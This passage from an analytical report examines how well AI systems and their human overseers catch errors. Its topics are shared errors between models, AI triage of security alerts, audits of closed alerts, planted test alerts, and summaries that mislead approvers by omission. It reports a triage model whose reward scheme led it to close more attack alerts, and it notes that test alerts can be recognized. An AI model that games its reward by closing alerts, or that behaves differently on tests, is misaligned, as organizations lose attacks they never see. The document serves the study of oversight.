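Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied a problem closer to the overseer's in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They measured false agreement, in which two models accept the same false claim, for 15 open models on five sets of claims. Its rate follows the previous section's formula for the joint miss rate, extended to models with different error rates. Pairs of models jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims when verdicts were taken from their text output, and 9.1% when verdicts were taken from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. The improvement came from greater accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the text verdicts.

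Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula explains why the benefit is small. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

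The same researchers also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave both models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both sentences, they share an error. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false agreements in text output. It cannot catch the rest, in which both models accept the false sentence and reject the true one.

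A small fact-checking experiment suggests that how much a second model's errors differ from the first's matters more than whether it comes from a different developer. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the researchers expected an auditor from another model family to share fewer errors with the judge, but it did not. Google's Gemma and the larger of two models from Alibaba's Qwen family had more similar errors than the two Qwen models had with each other. The second stage whose errors were least consistent with the judge's (0.34, on the scale that CAPA extends) improved accuracy the most, by 10 points, while the one with the most similar errors (0.65) improved it by 3. The difference came from pairing a model that was reluctant to commit itself with a decisive one. The experiment covered only six set-ups and two judges, which is too few to establish a general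 rule.

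## Alert triage by one system and the alerts it closes

The manufacturer in the earlier example lost $64,000 after its model closed an alert that a fraud analyst would otherwise have read. Computer security teams face the same problem on a larger scale, and researchers have tested models on their alerts in some detail. Security analysts at a large organization may receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless. An analyst, or increasingly a model, has to decide which ones to investigate fully.

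### From detector to closure

Triage begins when a detector raises an alert. The detector is often a fixed rule that matches a suspicious pattern, such as a web server repeatedly returning errors to the same visitor. That visitor may be an attacker guessing the addresses of hidden pages, or a harmless program following an outdated link. The alert alone may not show which, so the model checks the organization's logs to see what else the visitor did and how often the rule fires on a normal day. It then escalates the alert to an analyst or closes it.

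When the model wrongly escalates an alert, an analyst spends some time on it and marks it as a false alarm. The organization can count these marks and use them to improve the rule or the model. When the model wrongly closes an alert, nobody looks at it again. The closure looks like the thousands of correct ones around it in the log, so the error is never discovered. It also counts towards the reduction in workload for which the organization bought the model. If the model uses past alerts to assess new ones, as the manufacturer's did, the wrong closure becomes a precedent for closing the next alert of the same kind.

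Analysts' feedback is therefore a biased guide for tuning a model, because it penalizes false alarms but not the wrong closures that no analyst saw. Feedback that covers both errors can still favour closing. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a small triage model by reinforcement learning, with a score for each decision. The model gained 1 point for closing a false alarm and nothing for escalating it to an analyst. It lost 1 point for closing an attack and gained half a point for escalating it. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing scores 1 − 2p on average and escalating scores 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 40%. In all six training runs, the model closed more of the alerts about types of attack that it had not met in training, 43–86% compared with 36% before. Canale considers the reward a plausible explanation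 but could not test it directly.

### ALERT-BENCH

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built ALERT-BENCH, a test in which a model has to find its own evidence. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a working security monitoring system. They then sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 were attack-related. For each alert, the model could search the surrounding records before deciding whether to escalate.

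The researchers compared five common ways of organizing this work. All five used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

| Approach | Attacks missed, out of 225 |
|---|---|
| Up to three searches, then a decision | 91 (40.4%) |
| Step-by-step search, followed by a review of its own decision | 115 (51.1%) |
| Step-by-step search, in which each result guides the next search | 116 (51.6%) |
| Majority vote of three step-by-step searches | 122 (54.2%) |
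| Search, followed by checking questions that the model writes and answers itself | 158 (70.2%) |

The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks. The checking questions used more than six times as much text per alert and missed the most.

One reason is that the model often treated alerts as harmless when its searches found nothing. With the step-by-step approach, it closed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned a record, but only 30.3% when at least one did. A search can miss a real attack because the model may have looked at the wrong hour, or the attack may have left no trace except the one that set off the alert. Across the five approaches, the model closed 1,148 investigations without finding any records, and 211 of them (18.4%) concerned attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert closed this way was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random.

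Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. In the first approach, the model reviewed its own decisions and changed 95 of them, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong, mostly by escalating harmless alerts that it had rightly closed. The checking questions corrected 25 decisions and made 132 wrong, and the number of attacks caught fell from 121 to 67. In Song's experiment, described earlier, fresh reviews by the same model did find additional errors, but the reviews in ALERT-BENCH took place in the same conversation that had produced the decision. In the first approach, 74 of the 95 changes happened without any new record, so the model was mostly reinterpreting evidence it already had.

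No one reviews an alert after it is closed, so closing one should require more evidence than escalating it. But four of the five approaches found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one.

All five approaches missed the same 26 attacks, a co-failure rate of 11.6%. If they had erred independently at the rates in the table, all five would have missed about nine in common. But 26 is far fewer than the 91 that the best approach missed on its own, so how a model investigates matters even when the model stays the same. An organization that escalated an alert whenever any of the five did would have caught 88% of the attacks and sent 27% of all alerts to its analysts.

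### A separate challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues used these results to design AIDA, a system that splits the work among separate calls to the model. An investigator gathers evidence and commits to a proposed decision. A challenger, which sees the evidence but not the investigator's reasoning, looks for contradictions and missing records. A judge then decides or orders another round of searches. Closing an alert requires positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or a search thorough enough to justify the closure.

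On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 attacks (3.1%) and escalated 18.4% of alerts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the five earlier approaches. It averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, and it cost about 11 cents per alert.

The fall in missed attacks appears to have come from the investigator, the system's first stage, rather than from the challenger or the judge. On a subset of 300 alerts that included 54 attacks, the investigator alone caught 50, the same number as the full system. Adding the challenger and judge reduced false alarms from five to one. In the main test, the judge overruled the investigator 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the investigator would have escalated. The most likely cause of the fall in missed attacks is the investigator's instructions, which described closing an alert as the higher-stakes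 decision and warned that an empty search does not show an alert to be harmless. The structured record of each search may also have helped.

AIDA's results depended heavily on the choice of model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, caught only 5 of the 54 attacks. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, which is about the same size, matched GPT-4.1's totals exactly and disagreed with it on only two of the 300 alerts. Qwen and GPT-4.1 each missed four attacks, so at least three of those must have been the same. Four misses are too few to estimate a correlation, but on these alerts, an organization that used Qwen to check GPT-4.1's closures would have caught at most one more attack.

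Separate roles also cannot make up for evidence that none of them has. In a second scenario with 20 attack alerts, AIDA missed one. The investigator had searched for a web address that occurred only once during the attack and found only the original alert. The challenger and the judge agreed with the investigator based on that incomplete evidence.

The main test was also less varied than its 1,247 alerts might suggest. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed only five attacks, fewer than AIDA missed, and raised no false alarms. Nobody could have known this beforehand, and on many public websites such errors are mostly harmless. But AIDA's 3.1% mainly reflects its performance on one kind of attack, probing a web server for weaknesses.

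### Tests that supply the evidence

Models score much higher when somebody has already selected the evidence. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, gave models 100 alerts, half of them attacks, each with a file of network traffic. OpenAI's GPT-5 classified 98% correctly and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 96%. On a second set with only five attacks, each model caught four.

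*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tested four models 100 times each on one attack, using only logs from the 30 minutes around the alert. The models labelled the attack malicious in about 93% of runs on average, and no model called it harmless in more than 4%. Without the evidence-gathering step, the same models never labelled it malicious. Because every run used the same attack, the 93% shows how consistently the models recognized that attack but little about how they would handle others. GPT-5-mini, which labelled the attack malicious every time, also answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs on harmless activity, which would have saved analysts no work.

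Several of these models are newer than GPT-4.1, which is another difference from ALERT-BENCH besides the supplied evidence. Supplying the evidence spares the models from deciding where to look and when to stop, the step at which the approaches in ALERT-BENCH most often went wrong. A mediating system in daily use has to make those decisions itself.

A test also needs enough attacks to show how often an agent misses them. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a perfect score for a triage agent on six invented alerts, four of them attacks. An agent that missed half of all attacks would still catch all four about one time in 16.

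### Limiting what the model may close

Canale tested a newer model, Google's Gemini 4, in a simulated company of 200 people. An attack often set off several alerts, so Canale counted it as lost only if the model closed all of them. Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from about 33 a day to 3, but it lost 12 of the 39 attacks that the detection software had found. A smaller Gemini model lost 17. Both models would have looked successful to a manager who tracked only the number of false alarms.

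Canale then improved the detection software and put a fixed policy in front of the model. The policy sends rare, severe signals and alerts with a high risk score straight to analysts, and it lets the model close the others only if the model states a confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulations, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached an analyst regardless of the model's decision. Gemini 4 missed none of the remaining 25, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further simulations, it missed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its decision.

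With this policy, the model is no longer a single point of failure for most of the attacks the detectors find. The risk score protects more than the confidence threshold does, because a model's stated confidence can be meaningless. For example, the small models Canale trained output a confidence of 0.9 for every answer.

Neither Canale nor Tsegai and colleagues tested human analysts on the same alerts, so their results cannot show whether a model misses more attacks than an overworked analyst would.

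### What escalated alerts leave out

An organization that wants to know how many attacks its model misses will probably start with the alerts its analysts have seen. ALERT-BENCH shows how misleading these can be. The published scores imply the following counts for the simplest approach and for AIDA:

| | Alerts escalated | Attacks among them | Alerts closed | Attacks among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
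| Up to three searches, then a decision | 135 | 134 | 1,112 | 91 |
| AIDA | 230 | 218 | 1,017 | 7 |

Of the alerts that the simplest approach escalated to analysts, 99% were real attacks and only one was a false alarm. With AIDA, 95% were real attacks and 12 were false alarms. Analysts who saw only the escalated alerts would find the simplest approach more precise, although it missed 13 times as many attacks.

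The miss rate is the share of all attacks that the model misses. Escalated alerts show only how many attacks it caught. Some missed attacks come to light later because they do visible damage, but waiting for damage is slow and expensive, and a careful intruder may avoid doing any. To estimate the rest, an organization has to examine closed alerts or test the model on cases whose answers it already knows.

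### Checking a random sample of closures

The organization can draw closed alerts at random and have analysts investigate them from the original records. Suppose they check 300 and find no attack. If a share q of all closures are attacks, the chance of finding none in the sample is:

(1 − q)³⁰⁰

For q = 1%, this comes to 4.9%. A clean sample would therefore be unlikely if more than about 1% of closures were attacks, but it doesn't rule out lower rates. When a sample of n closures contains no attacks, the 95% upper confidence limit on q is about 3/n.

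If 300 randomly chosen closed alerts are checked and none is an attack, the 95% upper limit on the share of closed alerts that are attacks is about 1%. For an organization that closes 10,000 alerts a day, that limit allows up to 100 missed attacks a day. If the organization catches 20 attacks a day, its miss rate could be between zero and 83%. Lowering the limit to one missed attack a day would take about 30,000 checks without finding an attack. At ten minutes per alert, 300 checks take 50 hours and 30,000 take 5,000 hours.

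Checking a random sample of closed alerts is much better at exposing a bad triage system than at confirming a good one. In ALERT-BENCH, 8% of the alerts closed by the simplest approach were attacks, so a random sample of 50 would almost certainly have included at least one. Attacks usually make up a far smaller share of alerts in real networks, so finding an equally severe failure there would take more checks.

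An organization can make better use of its analysts' time by sampling suspicious kinds of closure more heavily. In ALERT-BENCH, about 18% of closures without any records were attacks, compared with about 9% of the others. The sample should still include some closures of every kind, chosen at random, because a model that picks its own closures for review may leave out the ones it got wrong.

These calculations assume that the reviewers recognize every attack they see. If they miss half, the limit after 300 clean checks doubles to 2%, or 200 attacks a day. Reviewers who read only the model's reason for closing an alert may well miss that many. Using another model to check is cheaper, but as the evidence on AI judges showed, a model tends to pass mistakes it would have made.

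### Planted test alerts

Almost all closed alerts are harmless, so reviewers have to check many of them to find a real attack. An organization can avoid this work by staging a harmless imitation of an attack, or replaying a recorded one, and letting the resulting alert enter the queue unmarked. A few people keep a list of these planted alerts and later count how many the model closed.

Because the organization knows how many attacks it planted, it can calculate a miss rate directly. If the model escalates all 300 planted attacks, the formula for random samples puts the miss rate below about 1% of attacks, whereas a sample of 300 closures with no missed attacks gives a limit of 1% of closures. If 20 real attacks a day set off alerts, the planted test would limit misses to about one every five days, compared with 100 a day for the sample of closures.

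The lower limit is valid only if real attacks resemble the planted ones. Canale's complete system detected 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types its rules had been tuned for, but only 14 of 81 (17%) of the types Canale had held back. Canale attributes this gap to the detection rules. An organization that planted only familiar attacks would have measured the 88% detection rate without learning that the system missed most attacks of other types. Checking a random sample of closed alerts can reveal kinds of attack that nobody thought to plant, so the two methods work best together.

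An organization that plants finished alerts in the model's queue tests only the model, while staging the attack activity also tests the detectors. In the three simulations with Gemini 4, the detection software found only 127 of 209 attacks, so the other 82 never reached triage.

Simulated attacks must not be recognizable as tests. If they all come from one test account, the model may escalate them for that reason and still close alerts about real attacks. Canale checked the simulated attacks for such clues and found that names and other identifiers did not distinguish them from ordinary activity, but timing and format did slightly.

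Planted attacks can also reveal when a new model version or an edited instruction has made triage worse. Canale recommends running simulated attacks every night, as software developers rerun their tests after each revision. A drop in the score can then alert the organization to the problem, even if the number of escalated alerts looks normal.

### The alarms that stopped in 2003

Regular test alerts can also reveal that a system has stopped raising alerts altogether. FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, had no such safeguard on August 14, 2003, when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

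According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), the last valid alarm reached FirstEnergy's control room at 14:14. The alarm software then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the system still collected accurate information about the grid, and the operators could have checked it by hand if they had known they needed to. Such systems can raise an alarm when their own alarm function fails, but FirstEnergy's lacked this feature.

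At 14:41 the main server failed, and its programs, including the stalled alarm software, moved automatically to a backup. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Each failure sent an automatic page to the company's IT staff, who did not tell the control room. They restarted the main server at 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen.

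The operators took the silence to mean that the grid was fine. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, called about a power line that had briefly tripped. FirstEnergy's own tools showed no sign of it, and an operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major lines failed after touching overgrown trees. A nuclear plant, AEP and regional coordinators also called, but the operators did not recognize the emerging problem. No operator told the IT staff that the alarms were not working until 15:42. The cascade of failures that caused the blackout began about 24 minutes later. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a separate review by NERC, the electricity industry's reliability council, describes the operators as "complicit" because they did not notice that the alarms had stopped.

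The alarm failure was only one cause of the blackout. FirstEnergy had also let trees grow too close to its lines. The regional coordinator should have provided a second check, but an analyst there had switched off the automatic runs of an important analysis program to fix a fault and forgot to switch them back on before going to lunch.

Staff who know that a system is down can look for information elsewhere, but FirstEnergy's operators did not know their alarms had failed. A triage model that wrongly closes one kind of alert can be even harder to notice, because the other kinds keep arriving. FirstEnergy would probably have found its fault soon after 14:14 if it had sent a test alarm through the whole system to the operators' screens every few minutes and used separate equipment to warn when one did not arrive. The diagnostics at 15:08 confirmed only that the programs were running.

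## Evidence summaries and the people who rely on them

When a model escalates an alert, the person who receives it needs a version they have time to read, so a mediating system usually provides a summary. The manufacturer's head of production read a four-line summary before approving the forged invoice. It contained three true statements and a recommendation that was reasonable based on those statements alone. The company lost $64,000 because the model left out a line about the bank account.

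### How a true summary misleads

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that omissions are hard to verify because missing information leaves nothing in the text to inspect. A summary can leave out a condition or quantity that changes the source's meaning even when the source supports every sentence in the summary. The head of production could have checked all four lines against the file without finding a mistake.

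A summary can also include the decisive fact but make it easy to miss. Suppose the model had written "known supplier, goods received, amount in line with the order, bank details updated, approval recommended". The new account is the fourth of five items, and "updated" makes the change sound routine. Many readers would phone to check if the summary had instead described the same change as "new bank account, requested by e-mail two days before the due date, not confirmed by telephone".

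A summary can lose doubt in the same way. If the model judged the e-mail 80% likely to be genuine, the word "updated" presents that estimate as fact. People do this too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations and found that "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis.

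### Why the reader is not an independent check

Suppose the summary leaves out the decisive fact in a share o of problem cases, and the reader overlooks it in a share m of the cases where the summary includes it. A reader who sees nothing else, and who has no reason to refuse a payment that looks ordinary, misses this share of problems:

o + (1 − o)·m

If a summary omits 10% of problems and its reader misses 5% of those it includes, the reader misses 14.5% of all problems. Training and extra time can lower the 5%, but even a perfect reader will miss the 10% that the summary left out. A company that tests its approvers on complete files will measure roughly the 5% and learn nothing about how much the summaries omit.

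The dependence does more harm when the same model also sorted the alerts. Suppose triage misses 10% of problems as well. If triage and the approver erred independently, 14.5 problems in 1,000 would get past both. But the manufacturer's model probably left the change of account out of the summary for the same reason it closed the alert. If it omits the decisive fact in exactly the cases it misclassified at triage, 100 problems in 1,000 get past both. The correlation between the model's misses and the approver's (φ) is then about 0.81. That is about twice the average of 0.39 that Kohli measured between different models, even though one of the two checks here is a person.

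### How much summaries leave out

The best measurements of omission come from medicine, where records are long and hospitals already use models to condense them. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize 25 hospital stays from the notes written during each stay. They also trained a detector on past admissions to predict which facts clinicians include in their own summaries. For each stay, the detector picked ten sentences from the notes that seemed important but that Gemini's summary did not cover. On average, 5.6 of the ten were clinically meaningful omissions according to at least one of the two board-certified clinicians who reviewed them.

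The number of omissions found depends on the search method. A rival detector that used a language model to judge importance found only 3.3 per summary, and neither method could have found more than ten. Relying on a single clinician's judgment raises the figure. Still, omissions are not rare, and they can far outnumber unsupported statements. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 statements that the record did not support. The two were about equally common in an older review of emergency-department summaries written by GPT-4, which found omissions in 47% of summaries and unsupported statements in 42%.

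An organization might ask a second model to check the summaries. Fox and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of clinical notes. The notes in each pair differed in one fact, which the researchers had removed, added or altered in one of them. Each AI judge read the transcript and scored both notes. Across eight judge designs, the flawed note got the lower score 79–94% of the time when the researchers had added or altered a fact, but only 50–63% of the time when they had removed one. Guessing would score 50%. Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not produce a usable detector.

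The model got better at detecting omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this procedure caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of complete ones, so nearly two-thirds of the incomplete notes still passed. A company that simply asks a second model whether a summary is accurate should expect it to flag invented sentences but very few omissions.

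### What a summary does to its reader

Experiments on consumers show that choosing which facts to summarize can be enough to change opinions. In April 2025, Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoridated water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food (*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, 2025). Each page had four results on benefits, four on harms and four that were neutral. Four-fifths of the participants also saw a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The summary drew entirely on the results on the page, so the participants who saw it got no facts that the others lacked.

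Participants then rated the subject on six-point scales. Compared with no summary, a summary of benefits raised their attitudes by 0.38 points and a summary of harms lowered them by 0.40. The standardized effects (Cohen's d) were 0.25 and 0.27, enough to move an average person to about the 60th percentile. Summaries of harms also shifted people's intentions and policy support by about 0.35 points, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. Placing a summary of harms at the top instead of the middle moved attitudes by a further 0.26 points.

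These shifts are modest and would change a decision only for someone already near the borderline. The participants also couldn't click on anything, and half of them finished the study in under five minutes. But the complete results were on the same screen as the summary, and people still leaned towards the half of the results selected for the summary.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI summary influences people differently when they read it before customer reviews rather than after. They asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then an AI summary and four customer reviews in either order, and rated the product on a five-point scale after each of the three steps. The researchers had edited the summaries to be wholly positive or wholly negative, which real ones seldom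 are. On average, a summary moved ratings in its own direction by about 0.9 points if it came before the reviews and about 0.4 if it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the two sources conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews.

So the original material can correct a first impression if people read it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. At the manufacturer, the summary gave the head of production no reason to open the forged e-mail.

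An organization also can't rely on its staff to report how much the summaries influence them. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the summary influenced participants more than the reviews did in 27–28% of cases, but participants ranked it as the more helpful of the two in only 16%. Positive summaries had much less influence than negative ones, but they may still be a risk in approvals. Approvers usually approve routine requests, so a reassuring summary doesn't have to change anyone's mind.

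### Checking an answer after seeing it

A diligent overseer might read the recommendation first and then investigate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 hard two-choice questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they read an AI's written answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time"; it was right on 75% of the questions.

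Doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer, on average, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even in a later group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have gained confidence whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, including claims that did not settle the question. Half the participants also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up, but these did not help. That half averaged 73%, and the other half averaged 74%.

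A separate group of ten people answered without any AI and averaged 73%. Their scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who had seen only the AI's answer. Two of the ten beat all 106 people who had AI advice, and two did worse than 98% of them. People who simply adopted the AI's answers would all score 75% and miss the same questions. The narrower spread among people who saw only the AI's answer is consistent with their having done this, but ten people outside the randomized trial are too few to establish it. If they did, the advice left average accuracy about the same and made people's mistakes more alike.

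An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 192 participants, offers a possible remedy. Participants who read the AI's arguments for both answers before questioning it were more accurate than the others when the AI's own answer was wrong. However, their overall accuracy was not significantly better.

Replacing the human reviewer with a second model does not avoid the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening step can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. Suppressing the influence of earlier claims can also remove helpful corrections.

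### Do trained professionals resist?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. According to the research review *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads people both to follow incorrect advice and to miss problems that the automated aid did not flag. Researchers can test the first error more easily than the second, and several have done so by giving doctors incorrect advice.

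*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions lowered the share of mammograms rated correctly from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and, even among very experienced ones, from 82% to 46%.

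Training in the use of AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course. According to NEJM Clinician, all of them could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients, and about 70% did, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions one group received. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 14 points lower. The newsletter attributes the gap to "AI exposure", but both groups had access to AI, so the trial measured the effect of erroneous advice.

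Other evidence is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had little stake in the answers. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, specialists received an AI-written report before some consultations. A classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of specialists who had received no report, which suggests that they did not simply copy the AI's conclusions. But unlike the head of production, these specialists had their own source of information, because they also met the patient.

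The direction of the effects therefore carries over from consumers to overseers more than their size does. Overseers know their field, answer for their decisions and may push back harder than consumers choosing a product. They also see summaries every day, nearly all of them sound, which builds trust more thoroughly than ten correct mammogram readings. Expertise gives only limited protection against omissions. An experienced treasurer may notice that a summary doesn't mention bank details and ask for them, but can't tell from experience that a particular supplier's account number changed on Tuesday.

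### What one informant can achieve

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), an economics paper, shows with a courtroom example that perfectly rational readers are also vulnerable. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but must report the outcome in full.

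Without any investigation, the judge acquits everybody. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates the innocent with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works and concludes that each of these 60 is as likely to be guilty as not, which is just enough to convict them, and acquits the other 40.

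The prosecutor has doubled the number of convictions without lying or hiding a result. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, with 30 convictions and 40 acquittals. The judge would also have been right 70 times by acquitting everybody without an investigation, so the information did not make the verdicts more accurate overall.

A stricter judge limits the damage. If the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least t, and t is above 30%, then at least a share t of the people with incriminating results must be guilty. Since that group contains all the guilty, who are 30% of defendants, it can make up at most this share of the total:

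conviction rate = 0.3 / t

At t = 0.5 this gives the original 60%. A judge who demands 90% certainty convicts 33%, which leaves the prosecutor only a small gain. The economist Matthew Robertson also finds that the prosecutor still benefits when the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, as long as the prosecutor does not underestimate that aversion. In a laboratory test reported in *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021), senders chose noisy signals and receivers followed them, much as the theory predicts.

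The same arithmetic applies to approvals. Suppose 30% of a department's unusual spending requests deserve approval, and an overseer approves any request that is at least as likely to be good as bad. Somebody who controls which checks feed into the summary could get up to 60% of the requests approved, and half of those approved would be bad. Even a template can have some of this effect. If it has fields for the amount, the contract and the delivery but none for the bank account, the summary can be accurate even though the investigation could not have found fraud involving the account. A model's accidental omissions will usually do less harm than a prosecutor's carefully designed investigation, but the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor investigates, and an overseer seldom knows what a model tends to leave out. An overseer who reads too much into a summary that shows no problems can make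 worse decisions than with no summary at all.

### When a second informant helps

Suppose there is also a defence lawyer, who wants acquittals and can order further tests on the 60 people with incriminating results. A test that proved guilt in one case would leave 29 guilty and 30 innocent people whom the judge could not tell apart, and the judge would acquit all 59. The prosecutor would then want a test that split this group further. Neither side can withdraw what the other has revealed, so one of them always gains by revealing more until the judge knows the truth about everyone.

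This argument holds only if both sides can order any test they like at no cost. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) explains that, in theory, full disclosure can arise when informants have opposing preferences, but the effect of competition depends on what information they can obtain and reveal. In Wu and Ye's experiment, two competing informants revealed more in total than one did.

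The real packaging supplier would have been an ideal second source for the manufacturer. It knew its own account number, wanted the money to arrive there, and could have confirmed the number in a phone call. A second manager who wanted the boxes paid for quickly would have had no reason to look for problems. A second model might have missed the fraud even if it looked, because it would have had only the forged e-mail to read.

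*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable information takes effort or money, two informants may each reveal less because they expect the other to reveal more. The person who depends on them can then be worse off than with one informant. An analyst who writes a shorter note because they assume the model will mention anything unusual is doing the same thing on a small scale. A second report also makes no difference if the overseer has time for only one and reads the model's summary.

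The second informant also has to know what the first one reported. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a British pilot in which a model summarized transcripts of asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. Applicants know what they said and have every reason to point out a missing detail, but they can only correct a summary if they see it. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an information service on immigration law, the summaries could "filter out" crucial information and the Home Office does not share them with applicants.

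### Compared with skimming

The strongest defence of summaries is that people cannot read everything. An approver with 80 requests to clear in a morning will not study 80 files, so the alternative to a flawed summary is a hurried look at the originals. Human summaries also have gaps. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinicians' notes against transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes came from two collections, which averaged 10.7 and 7.1 discrepancies per note.

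The asylum pilot partly supports this defence. Officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster, according to the minister Norris (2026), in *Asylum*. EIN reports that the Home Office reviewed the outcomes and saw no apparent effect on the quality of decisions. However, specialists had checked every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about decisions based on such summaries, which officials would receive in ordinary use unless somebody kept checking.

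*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. In Recchia and colleagues' study, by contrast, the ten unaided participants did about as well as those with AI advice, but they had 20 minutes per question, which gave them time to research rather than skim.

Whether a summary is better than skimming also depends on how many people check the file. Suppose an overseer who skims a file notices the decisive fact 60% of the time. In the earlier example, a reader of the summary notices it 85.5% of the time, so a lone overseer should use the summary. But three overseers who skim independently would all miss the fact in 6.4% of cases, while three who read the same summary would all miss it in about 10%. Skimmers tend to skip the same dull appendix, so their real advantage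 would be smaller. Still, giving all three reviewers the same summary can make an organization more likely to miss the fact, even though each reviewer is more likely to notice it.

An organization can usually rely on summaries and still spend some of the time they save reading the originals. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation, though that means reading at least part of the file first. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the AI's output easy to verify, which is a reason to link each line of a summary to its source. Links don't show what a summary has left out, so a fixed rule is safer for facts that should always appear. The manufacturer's payment software, which raised the original alert, could have printed the change of account number above the summary, where the model could not remove it, and the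 head of production could have read it in about two seconds.

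## Approvals: when several approvers amount to one

Showing the changed account number on a line above the summary would have helped the manufacturer's approver. Most companies also divide the work of making a large payment among several people. Such controls are much older than AI, and they depend on those people knowing different things.

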